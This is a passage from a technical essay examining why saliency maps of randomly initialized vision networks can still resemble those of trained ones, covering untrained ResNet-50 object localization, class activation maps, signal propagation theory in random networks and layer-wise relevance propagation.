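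The choice of activation function, the curve applied to each response, matters most on the bird images. ReLU and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) work well, while sigmoid and arctan, which level off for large inputs, do much worse. Softplus's success is hard to reconcile with the conjecture as stated, because softplus never outputs zero and so never fully suppresses a response.

A short calculation suggests a modified version. If a filter has no bias term and its weights are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then its response z to a patch p, the list of values it covers, is normally distributed over random draws of the weights. The mean of z is 0 and its standard deviation is σ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector. For any patch that is not all zeros, z is negative half the time, so ReLU sets about half of the filter responses to zero whether the patch shows plain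 sky or feathers. The remaining responses are larger on average where ‖p‖ is larger, since the average output after the ReLU is σ‖p‖/√(2π).

On this account, the sum over channels measures local signal strength. The account also explains most of the activation results. The average of softplus(z) grows with the spread of z, as it does for ReLU, but the average of sigmoid(z) is exactly 1/2 and that of arctan(z) is exactly 0 for any spread, because positive and negative responses balance out. With arctan, the features may therefore still contain the object even if the sum over channels doesn't show it. The 45.5 percent for sigmoid on ImageNet fits this account less well.

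A plain but very bright sky could produce a strong signal despite having little texture. The preference for texture may come from pooling. ResNet-50 has a max-pooling layer near the input, which keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood. This raises responses more in regions where they vary than in uniform regions. Cao and Wu did not test pooling separately.

They also did not rule out a simpler contribution from zero padding. Convolutional layers usually pad the image with a border of zeros so that filters can cover the edge pixels. Patches at the border then contain zeros and give weaker responses, which would push the box towards the centre, where photographers tend to put the subject. A fixed box in the middle of the picture would have been a stricter baseline than a box around the whole picture. Centring can't explain why the published heatmaps pick out several separate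 objects in some photographs, but the accuracy figures don't show how much of the 9.4 points it accounts for.

Cao and Wu also put the masks to practical use. They made training pictures for a second network by keeping the patches that the untrained network had marked as object and filling the rest with background from another photograph. When they pretrained on 10,000 images, a strict measure of object detection rose from 45.9 to 48.5. Mixing patches at random gave 47.4, so the masks themselves were worth about one point. (A mask that merely favoured the centre might have helped too.)

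The vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes each patch's representation using all the others, instead of sliding filters across the picture. Training raises its localization score from 40.5 to 50.9 percent on ImageNet and from 31.9 to 48.6 percent on the birds. Cao and Wu conclude from this large gap that the tendency to locate objects belongs to convolutional networks. Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, since an untrained VGG-16 is also convolutional but does hardly better than the untrained transformer. AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, gets 34.6 percent on ImageNet, which is worse than boxing the whole image. But an untrained Inception v3, the network on which Adebayo and colleagues ran most of their randomization tests, locates objects slightly more often than a trained ResNet-50 does.

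### Activations and class scores

None of these boxes depends on a class score. SCDA uses only the last feature maps, which come before the output layer, so its map of a photograph is the same whether the class of interest is "corn" or "dog".

ResNet-50 turns feature maps into class scores in two steps. It averages each map over its 49 positions, which is called global average pooling, and then takes a weighted sum of the averages, with a separate set of weights vₖ for each class. For one class the score is

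S = (1/49) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) + constant, where M(i, j) = Σₖ vₖAₖ(i, j).

M is the class activation map, or CAM. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it and found that networks with global average pooling keep their ability to localize up to the final layer. Apart from the factor of 49, M(i, j) is the contribution of position (i, j) in the last feature maps to the class score. SCDA computes the same sum with every vₖ replaced by 1.

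Both maps are therefore faithful, but to different quantities. The SCDA map correctly shows where the last layer is active, whether or not the network is trained, while the CAM correctly shows which positions raise or lower one class score. The SCDA map would be wrong as an explanation of the "corn" score for either network, because it leaves out the weights for the corn class.

Cao and Wu also drew boxes from CAMs, and here training made a large difference. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 52.9 percent with trained weights to 33.8 percent with random ones, five points below the whole-image baseline. On the birds it fell from 50.0 to 26.0 percent, above the 19.1 percent baseline but far below the 41.8 percent that SCDA achieved with untrained weights. The features of an untrained ResNet-50 have structure that a person would recognize as meaningful, but a map of its class scores mostly loses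 that structure.

This agrees with the Grad-CAM result in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a network that ends with global average pooling and one layer of class weights, the gradient of S with respect to every entry of Aₖ is vₖ/49, so Grad-CAM is the CAM divided by 49, with negative values removed. Randomizing the output layer replaces all the vₖ, so a faithful map of the class score should change at once. The Grad-CAM maps did change at once on Inception v3, which also ends this way.

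The 33.8 percent doesn't show that the random class score is unrelated to the object. Suppose a picture has four positions and only two feature maps.

| | Sky | Grass | Bird's head | Bird's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Second feature map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| SCDA map | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| CAM with class weights (0.5, −0.4) | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| CAM with class weights (−0.3, −0.2) | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.9 |

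The mean of the SCDA map is 5, so thresholding at the mean marks only the bird. The same rule marks the sky and the bird's head in the first CAM, and the sky and the grass but not the bird in the second. Yet in both CAMs the bird's two positions have the largest absolute values. In the last row, the bird has the largest effect on the class score, but that effect is negative.

The same holds on average for any feature maps. If the class weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of M(i, j)² over random draws is σ² Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)². The positions where the last layer is most active therefore tend to have the largest effect, positive or negative, on a random class score. An unsigned CAM from an untrained network should then mark objects more often than a signed one. Cao and Wu don't report that measurement, and it would matter in practice only if the score varied noticeably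 from picture to picture, which is a question for the theory of random networks' outputs.

This network's features give good support to premise 2 of the objection, that randomization can leave part of the function's dependence on the input intact. It is still unclear whether its class scores do too. As with the linear model, the answer may depend on whether the maps keep their signs.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) provide a little evidence on class scores. They randomized a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from the output layer down. They made saliency maps with DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image and passes the differences back through the network. In an occlusion test that greys out pixels, the maps did considerably worse as more layers were randomized. But the map from a fully randomized network still did slightly better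 than a map of random noise of the same coarseness, and they suggest that the architecture accounts for the difference. If that is right, the pixels that drive an untrained network's class score overlap a little with those that drive the trained network's score.

### Structured features in other untrained networks

Researchers had noticed before Cao and Wu that random features can be useful. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) asked why object recognition systems sometimes work well when only their last step is trained. They concluded that some architectures combining convolution with pooling are frequency selective (a unit responds best to stripes of a certain spacing) and translation invariant (shifting the picture doesn't change the response), whatever their weights. They attributed a "surprising fraction" of the performance of some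 leading methods of the time to architecture alone, and used random weights to compare candidate architectures quickly before training any.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Let a random filter w slide around a strip x of n pixels whose ends are joined, and let the pooling step add up the squares of all the responses zᵢ. By Parseval's theorem,

Σᵢ zᵢ² = (1/n) Σ_f |ŵ(f)|² |x̂(f)|²,

where x̂(f) and ŵ(f) measure how much of each spatial frequency f the strip and the filter contain. Any filter has some frequency at which |ŵ(f)| is largest, and the pooled unit responds most strongly to stripes of that frequency. Shifting the strip changes only the phase of x̂(f), which drops out of the formula. New random weights would change the preferred spacing but not the fact that the unit has one.

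The deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky proposed in 2018, is often mentioned alongside these results, but it is a different kind of evidence. It starts with a convolutional network f with random weights θ and a fixed random input r. To restore a damaged picture x₀, one adjusts θ to reduce ‖f(r; θ) − x₀‖² and stops before the network reproduces the damage too. This works because the network fits the regular parts of a natural image sooner than it fits noise. People call the network untrained because the method needs no collection of training images, but fitting x₀ changes its random weights. The method therefore shows that architecture influences what a network learns first, whereas a fully randomized network in a saliency test shows what the network computes before it has learned anything.

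Neuroscientists have looked for structure in single units, mainly to find out whether a brain could recognize faces or numbers without visual experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues drew 100 sets of random weights for AlexNet and recorded the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. On average, 250 units (standard deviation 63) responded significantly more to faces than to other images. The team used a threshold of p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of units, so chance alone would produce about 22 units that seem to favour faces, less than a tenth of the number observed. The units also preferred faces in sets of pictures that were not used to select them.

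Baek and colleagues also found units selective for objects other than faces. In one comparison, 465 units were selective for faces and 772 for horns. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, 39 had selective units, and these tended to have a simple, distinctive shape. This makes it more likely that the face-selective units respond to a rough arrangement of light and dark than to faces as such.

The untrained network also can't identify a face by itself. To detect faces, Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on labelled examples of the network's responses. This classifier produced the output from the untrained network's features, much as the SCDA rule produced the boxes in Cao and Wu's experiment.

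Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for such units in 20 untrained networks, five random initializations each of AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. None of these networks met their criterion for selectivity across faces, bodies and scenes, whereas trained networks reliably did. They explicitly contrast this result with the earlier claim about faces.

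However, the two criteria are very different. Dipani and Ratan Murty required a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each of the other categories separately, at a threshold corresponding to p ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹². When they relaxed the threshold to p ≈ 0.003, they found selective units in untrained networks, but the selectivity did not carry over consistently to new images. This is where the results actually conflict, because Baek and colleagues' units did generalize to new faces. Until someone applies both criteria to the same random networks, the safest reading is that untrained networks have weak preferences for some categories, and that training makes these preferences stronger and more reliable.

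Claims about number-selective units, which respond most to a particular number of dots, have a similar history. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that 12.8 percent of the units in an untrained network passed a standard statistical test for number selectivity, compared with 9.6 percent in the same network after training on object recognition. The paper attributes this result to the small number of test images. With a larger sample, too few units passed to plot the curves that had resembled those of monkey neurons. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports a substantial share of number-selective units before training, but their responses varied more than those in the trained network, and their preferred numbers clustered at the two ends of the range. A unit that prefers the smallest or largest number may only be responding less,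 or more, as the number of dots grows.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared untrained networks with networks trained on natural photographs. The two had similar selectivity in single units and performed similarly on basic number comparisons. In the pattern across many units, however, training had separated the representation of number from that of proportion, which made it easier to read off the number correctly when the two conflicted. A unit-by-unit explanation could therefore be accurate and look much the same before and after training, yet miss what training changed.

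## How far the class score of a fully randomized network depends on the image

An untrained ResNet-50 has feature maps that mark objects, but most saliency maps explain a class score. If a network with random weights gives almost every picture the same score for "corn", then no part of any picture has much effect on that score, and a correct map shows almost nothing. The variation in the score depends on how much of the difference between two pictures remains after the last layer. A good theory of this exists for wide, fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

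### How two pictures become alike

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of inputs to the unit, and draw the biases with variance σ_b². Each response is then a sum of many random terms, so the responses in a wide layer follow a normal distribution. Two quantities are enough to describe what the layer does to a pair of pictures: the average squared response to each picture, and the correlation c between the responses to the two pictures. These determine the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer matched the calculation closely.

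With ReLUs, no biases and σ_w² = 2, the average squared response stays the same from layer to layer, because the ReLU removes half of it and the factor of 2 restores it. The correlation at the next layer is

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two pictures that start out uncorrelated (c = 0) have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Repeating the calculation gives 0.87 after ten layers and about 0.99 after fifty. The correlation rises because the ReLU leaves no negative values, so even two unrelated sets of responses share a positive average.

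How fast the pictures merge depends on the slope of this map at c = 1, which Poole and colleagues call χ₁. It equals σ_w² times the average squared slope of the activation function. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where similar pictures become more similar at each layer and all pictures end up fully correlated. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where similar pictures drift apart. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, so σ_w² = 2 gives χ₁ = 1, the boundary between the two phases.

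Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, show that away from the boundary the correlation approaches its limit exponentially, as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers. The depth scale ξ grows without bound as χ₁ approaches 1. The same χ₁ multiplies the average squared gradient at each step backwards through the network, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, networks could be trained only if their depth was not much larger than ξ, which is a reason to choose starting weights near the boundary when training deep networks. On the boundary, the formula above implies that 1 − c shrinks only as 1/l² in deep networks, so differences between pictures fade slowly in a network with standard random weights.

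Skip connections slow the loss further. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, prove that with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, skip connections make the correlation approach its limit polynomially rather than exponentially with depth. They also find that it remains well away from that limit at the depths people normally use. For ReLU, suppose a block without biases adds its unchanged input to the output of a random branch, and the two are equally strong on average. The correlation after the block is then the average of c and c′, so it rises more slowly. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.16, 0.28 and 0.38 after successive blocks, compared with 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after successive plain layers. After 16 blocks, the number in ResNet-50, it is about 0.82, compared with 0.93 after 16 plain layers. Yang and Schoenholz warn that their results may not carry over to the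 residual networks used for photographs, because the networks they studied have no convolutions or batch normalization.

### What is left for a map to explain

Over random draws of the weights, a class score in such a network behaves like the sum of a part that all images share and a part specific to each image. If the score has variance q, the shared part has variance cq and the specific part has variance (1 − c)q. The scores of two images therefore typically differ by √(2(1 − c)) times the typical size of a score. This factor is 0.6 for c = 0.82 and about 0.15 for the plain network with fifty layers.

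So the theory does not support a blanket claim that random networks ignore their input. At the depth of ResNet-50, with standard weights and skip connections, the score should still vary a good deal between unrelated pictures. It becomes nearly constant only in very deep plain networks or well inside the ordered phase, for instance when biases are large compared with the weights. (Without biases, "constant" can only apply to pictures of equal overall strength, since doubling every pixel value still doubles the score.)

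When χ₁ = 1, the network makes very different images more alike but keeps tiny differences at almost their original size. The plain gradient therefore does not fade with depth, even where replacing the whole image would barely change the score. So a gradient map of a very deep random network can be correct about tiny changes but a poor guide to the effect of any large one, such as hiding part of the image. In the ordered phase, the effects of tiny and large changes both vanish.

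### Simple functions, but of what?

A second body of work concerns the kind of function a random network computes. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) consider wide random ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes by the sign of the output. They prove that for large n the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. For 10,000 bits, this bound is about 13 flips. If the bits are flipped at random instead, the number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, and it was about n/3 in simulations with two hidden layers. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible ones, the nearest string in the other class is one flip away, and changing the class with random flips takes two.

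A rough argument explains the linear growth. If the output has typical size √Q, flipping one bit changes it by about 2√(Q/n), up or down. After h flips, the changes add up like a random walk to about 2√(hQ/n). This reaches √Q, enough to reverse the sign, when h is about n/4. The argument assumes that successive changes are independent. De Palma and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the average number of random flips needed to reverse the sign is at least some fixed fraction of n, but they do not determine that fraction.

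Two networks can both be simple, in the sense of being hard to change with a few bit flips, and have nothing else in common, so this result does not defend a method that failed the randomization test. The theorem holds for any activation function, including none, and a plain weighted sum of the bits with random weights meets the bound of √(n/(2π ln n)) exactly. Redrawing the weights completely changes the correct map of this sum, apart from the effects of the input values. Scrambling the pixel order in every picture would also leave the statistical behaviour of a fully connected random network the same, so such a network has no general tendency to depend on objects more than on background. Any such tendency has to come from convolution and pooling or from the pixel values themselves.

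In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) ask which components make random networks simple. They mostly use small fully connected networks with two inputs, each a number between −1 and 1. They draw random weights, compute the output on a regular grid of input pairs, and treat the result as a greyscale picture. This picture shows how the output varies with the two inputs and is unrelated to edges or textures in a photograph.

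They measure its complexity in three ways:

- Fourier frequency: they write the function as a sum of waves and take the average frequency k, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of each wave: Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k). A function with strength 4 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 6 gets (4 + 6)/5 = 2.
- Polynomial order: the same average, with Chebyshev polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
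- Compressibility: the size of the dictionary that the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm builds for the list of outputs.

The three measures agree closely. Network width did not affect complexity. Practically all random ReLU networks had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with GELU and similar smooth relatives of ReLU were almost as simple, though their complexity rose slightly with depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose dramatically with depth and weight size.

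Skip connections reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function and at any depth. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the path that bypasses the nonlinear steps. Layer normalization, which rescales the responses in a layer to mean 0 and variance 1, removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as gating does, increased complexity even with ReLUs. Simplicity is therefore not a property of neural networks in general. As a counterexample, the team built a network whose random versions have equal strength at all frequencies. Its outputs looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

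The insensitivity of ReLU networks to weight size fits the signal propagation theory, because without biases, doubling all the weights in a layer only doubles its responses and leaves the formula for c′ unchanged. The very large errors of integrated gradients on Kokhlikyan and colleagues' partly randomized Inception networks are harder to reconcile with a smooth, simple function. Findings from a network with two inputs may not carry over to one with 150,000.

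*Neural Redshift* also reports that an architecture's complexity with random weights correlates strongly with its complexity after training. Trained and untrained networks therefore resemble each other in how fast their output varies, and this resemblance comes from the architecture. But a saliency map shows which inputs make the output vary. For example, the functions f(x, y) = x and f(x, y) = y are equally simple by all three measures, but their correct gradient maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

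### A full randomization with some trained parts left

*Playing the network backward* applies the cascading test to 565 ImageNet photographs and three trained networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It redraws the weights of the convolutional and linear layers with Kaiming normal initialization, a standard scheme that keeps signal strength roughly steady in ReLU networks, and draws the biases with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The paper calls each network fully randomized at the end of the cascade, but this is true only of VGG-16. ResNet-50 keeps the trained values in its batch normalization layers. ViT-B/16 keeps its trained layer normalization, position codes and the weights that compute queries, keys and values for attention. Those attention weights make up about a quarter of the weights in each block.

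The table shows, for some of the methods, how similar the trained network's maps are to the randomized network's. Each cell gives the rank correlation of absolute scores, then the HOG correlation.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
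| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.18 / 0.13 | −0.50 / 0.15 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

The LIME and KernelSHAP rows are the most useful here, because these methods never read the network's weights. They divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hide many combinations of them. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the class score from which patches are visible, and each patch's weight in that sum is its importance score. HOG records outlines, and the patches have the same outlines whichever network is explained, so the HOG correlations of about 0.86 are not the clear failure they would normally be. The rank correlations are much lower, so the patches that mattered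 for the trained network's score were mostly different from those that mattered for the randomized network's.

This measures fairly directly how much of the score's dependence on the image survives full randomization. On VGG-16, where no trained values remain, the rank correlation is between 0.08 and 0.26. These figures are rough, because both methods estimate their scores from a limited number of samples, and the estimation error lowers the correlation. Maps made of large uniform patches also don't compare directly with maps of single pixels. A modest overlap could explain part of the 0.34 that LRP-ε retains, but not maps that look the same.

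On ResNet-50, by contrast, the paper reports that the randomized network's output no longer depended on the superpixels at all, so LIME and KernelSHAP returned constant maps. The paper assigns these a similarity of 0 by convention. For a network like this, a constant map correctly explains how hiding patches affects the class score. A recognizable picture of the object would be wrong if a reader took its brightness as the size of an effect.

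Not all untrained ResNets ignore the image. The theory predicts substantial variation at this depth, and Cao and Wu's untrained ResNet-50 located objects. A likely cause of the insensitivity here is the trained batch normalization, although the paper doesn't investigate it. When a trained network is in use, each batch normalization layer subtracts a stored mean from a channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned constant and adds another. The stored values suit the responses of the trained filters. If the random filters respond much more weakly, the constants dominate the result, and they are the same for every photograph. The layer then acts like a large bias, which pushes a random network into the ordered phase. One could check this by recomputing the stored means and standard deviations for the randomized network before making the maps.

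On the transformer, the αβ-LRP rule, which passes positive and negative contributions back separately, retains a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of any method on any of the three networks. But the transformer still had its trained attention weights, so we can't attribute that similarity to the architecture alone.

When two maps look similar, the paper compares the calculations that produced them. It treats a backward method as a random walk from the output through the network's units to the pixels, and measures the distance between the walks in two networks, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance between trained and randomized networks levels off near the value for two independently randomized networks (0.94 to 0.97 in most cases), even where the maps keep some structure. So the method does respond to the weights, but the difference is lost when its results reach the pixels.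 The paper adds that such a map still fails the randomization test and is still unsuitable for debugging.

That measurement can't show whether a similar map is faithful. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's function, but the distance is no longer zero because the walks now pass through differently numbered units. A large distance shows that two networks reach their outputs by different routes, which would also be true of almost any two separately trained networks.

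### Rescaling a map that is close to zero

The other methods in the ResNet-50 column returned non-constant maps, even though hiding superpixels did not change the score they were explaining. The integrated gradients map for the randomized network had a HOG correlation of 0.42 with the map for the trained network. For Grad-CAM++, the rank correlation between the two maps was −0.50, so positions that scored high for one network tended to score low for the other.

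These results can all be correct, because multiplying every score in a map by the same positive number changes neither its rank correlation nor its HOG correlation with another map. Suppose a trained network gives a photograph a score of 15 and a black image a score of 1, while a randomized network gives them 5.001 and 5.000. The integrated gradients maps must add up to 14 and 0.001. If the second map ranks the pixels much as the first does, the two count as nearly identical, even though the second map's total correctly shows that the photograph made almost no difference to the randomized network's score.

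Displaying the maps has the same effect. A common procedure divides every score by the largest absolute score in the map, and *Playing the network backward* does this for several of its other measurements. A map that is exactly zero stays blank, but one with scores of a billionth looks as bright as the map of a trained network. The viewer may then be seeing a correct ranking of negligible effects, rounding error, or an artefact of the method, and can't tell which from the picture alone. Sundararajan and Taly made this kind of complaint about rescaled MNIST maps.

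Even unscaled maps would not be fully comparable between networks, because class scores have no fixed unit. Multiplying all the output weights by ten makes every gradient ten times larger without changing which class scores highest. It is more useful to compare the map's total with the score itself, or with how much scores differ between photographs. In the example, the photograph accounts for 14 of the trained network's 15 points and for 0.001 of the randomized network's 5.001.

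On this account, a method could correctly return the outline of a bird for both the trained and the randomized network, if hiding the bird changed the randomized network's score more than hiding the sky did and the method gave that network's outline its true, negligible magnitude. The objection to the randomization test would then apply to the shape of the map but not to its magnitude, since a person who saw both maps with their magnitudes intact could easily tell the networks apart.

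## A VGG-16 with its upper layers randomized

At every stage of a cascade except the last, random layers sit on top of trained ones. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map must keep some of its original structure at these stages, because the random layers receive only the output of the trained layers below them.

They illustrate this with VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and no skip connections. They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its weights up to layer 12, and randomized all the weights above that, repeating this with five different seeds. The paper doesn't explain how it counts layers, so it's unclear how many trained layers they kept. If only layers with weights count, they kept twelve of the thirteen convolutional layers. But torchvision, the library that supplied the network, numbers layers from zero and includes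 ReLUs and pooling, so its layer 12 is only the sixth convolutional layer.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of methods to which SplitLRP belongs. Let aⱼ be the activation (output value) of unit j, wⱼₖ the weight from unit j to unit k in the layer above, and Rₖ the part of the class score that unit k has received on the way back to the pixels, called its relevance. The basic rule is

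Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ] Rₖ.

Each unit thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Without bias terms, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current out.

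In a ReLU network without biases, using the basic rule in every layer gives exactly gradient times input, including the gradient's noise. Most users therefore modify the rule. The γ-rule replaces each weight w in the formula with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit has relevance 4 and two inputs that contributed 6 and −2. The basic rule gives them scores of 6 and −2. With γ = 1, the contributions become 12 and −2, so the inputs receive 4.8 and −0.8. The scores still add up to 4, but they cancel less. Samek and colleagues describe the effect as smoothing, and also as biasing the gradient towards positive values, an idea that guided backpropagation shares.

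Binder and colleagues decreased γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used the basic rule in the fully connected ones. They used separate rules for the pooling layers and the pixels.

### What stayed relevant and what stayed irrelevant

Binder and colleagues explained the scores for "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church", each for a different photograph. In the trained network's maps, strong positive or negative relevance fell on a face and hat, the outline of the fish, the contours of fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole. The same features stood out after randomization. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass received little relevance before or after.

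They then tested whether this structure was already present at layer 12 by using LRP to explain the sum of all activations at that layer, which does not involve the layers above. Uniform surfaces such as the lake and the grass already had low relevance in the resulting map. So a map that uses no class score resembles the maps of the trained and the partly random network.

This evidence comes from comparing maps for three photographs by eye. The paper gives no similarity figures for them, noting only that similarity stays well above zero, especially for absolute scores. All three kinds of map also pass through the same trained lower layers under the same LRP rules, so some of the resemblance could come from the method. The case for calling these maps faithful therefore depends on two theoretical arguments.

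### Pixels that cannot matter

We can write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that keeps its trained weights and g is the part above it. If changing pixel i doesn't change φ(x), then g receives the same input and returns the same score, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map must therefore give pixel i a value at or near zero both before and after randomization.

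Pixels that score zero in both maps can raise a similarity score considerably, as the black pixels of MNIST digits did. Suppose φ does not depend on a fraction p of the pixels, and the scores of the other pixels are unrelated in the two maps. The unsigned rank correlation is then about 3p/(3p + (1 − p)²), which is 0.48 when p is 0.2 and 0.86 when p is 0.5. If signs are kept, and positive and negative scores are equally common, the correlation is 0.

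The argument about g and φ is a matter of logic, but in photographs a trained φ probably responds at least slightly to almost every pixel, even in a lake. If changing a pixel moves φ(x) by at most δ, the score moves by at most Lδ, where L measures how steep g is. A steep random g can turn a small δ into a noticeable change in the score, so the practical claim is only that pixels with a small δ tend to remain less important than others.

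Some LRP rules can also assign relevance to an input on which the function does not depend, as Sarpong and Commey note. For example, suppose two hidden units each copy a pixel of brightness 2, a third copies another pixel of brightness 3, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus the third. The first pixel cancels out and has no effect on the output, which is 3. The basic rule gives that pixel 2 − 2 = 0. With γ = 1, the units' contributions become 4, −2 and 6, and the pixel receives 3 × (4 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Integrated gradients and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features) give it zero, so the argument fits those methods better than it fits the method used in the experiment.

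This explains why the lake stayed dark in the maps, but not why the fish didn't, since a random g could ignore the fish as well.

### Why strong activations tend to stay important

Theorem 2 in the same paper addresses the fish. It concerns a unit in the first random layer, with some of its inputs divided into a strong set and a weak set. All activations are nonnegative, and every strong one is at least K times as large as every weak one. The unit's new weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The theorem addresses how likely the weak set is to contribute more than the strong set.

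The strong set contributes L = Σ wₗxₗ and the weak set S = Σ wₛxₛ. Both sums are normal with mean 0, and their variances are σ²Σxₗ² and σ²Σxₛ². They are independent because they share no weights. The ratio S/L of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, whose scale is the ratio of their standard deviations:

r = √(Σxₛ²/Σxₗ²).

The probability that this ratio exceeds 1 is arctan(r)/π. If there are m weak activations for every strong one, r is at most √m/K, so the probability is at most arctan(√m/K)/π. When the strong activations are five times larger than the weak ones (K = 5), this bound is 0.063 if the two sets are equal in size and 0.12 if the weak set is four times as large.

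The theorem as printed gives this figure as the probability that 0 < L ≤ S, which isn't quite right, because S/L also exceeds 1 when both sums are negative and S is more negative. By symmetry, that case accounts for half the probability, so the event in the theorem has a probability of at most 0.031 or 0.061. The figures 0.063 and 0.12 are correct given L > 0, which the proof in the supplement assumes. The theorem also states an equality, but the proof establishes only an upper bound. These errors don't weaken the argument for signed contributions.

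For an unsigned map, the relevant probability is that the weak set has the larger effect in either direction, which is twice the conditional probability. The table gives the probabilities for K = 5 when all activations within a set are equal.

| Weak activations per strong one | S ≥ L, given L > 0 | S ≥ L and L > 0 | S larger in absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.061 | 0.24 |
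| 25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

A small object can thus have a lower total than a large, weakly active background. People viewing a saliency map more often compare brightness per pixel, so the supplement replaces the sums with averages. This changes √m/K to 1/(K√m), and a large background then makes a reversal less likely. With four weak activations per strong one, the conditional probability falls from 0.12 to 0.032.

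Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from real activations in three trained image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. They did not estimate them in VGG-16. They compared the top 5, 10 or 15 percent of a layer's activations with the bottom 10 to 50 percent, and described the probabilities as rather low. In some ResNet-50 layers they were almost zero, because so many activations in the bottom half were zero or close to it. But comparing the top 5 percent with the bottom 50 leaves out the 45 percent in between, which also contribute to the unit's output. The estimates therefore support the claim that the strongest activations usually outweigh the weakest, but are weaker evidence of how closely the whole pattern survives.

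### From activations to map scores

Theorem 2 concerns what happens inside the network, regardless of the explanation method. Applying it to saliency maps requires a further assumption, which the paper calls monotonicity. Suppose two inputs feed only into the same unit, and that unit has positive relevance. If both inputs contribute positively and the first contributes at least as much as the second, monotonicity requires the first input's score to be at least as large in absolute value as the second's. The supplement proves that this holds for gradient times input, Shapley values and the LRP variant LRP-β.

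The plain gradient does not have this property, because a unit's gradient with respect to input i is wᵢ whenever the unit is on, however strong the input is. Theorem 2 therefore gives no reason to expect similar gradient maps after randomization, and the gradient's success in the test is not evidence against the theorem.

In a real convolutional network, each activation feeds many units, and the relevance it receives from them may partly cancel. The paper acknowledges that its result covers only a single unit, and it relies on the VGG-16 pictures to suggest that whole networks behave the same way. That seems plausible only for absolute scores. The random upper layers act on the activations at layer 12 much as a random weighted sum acts on pixels, and for that sum only the unsigned map resembled the image. The paper says that the test is least fair to faithful methods when it uses absolute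 scores.

 The paper itself says that the test is least fair to faithful methods when it uses absolute scores.

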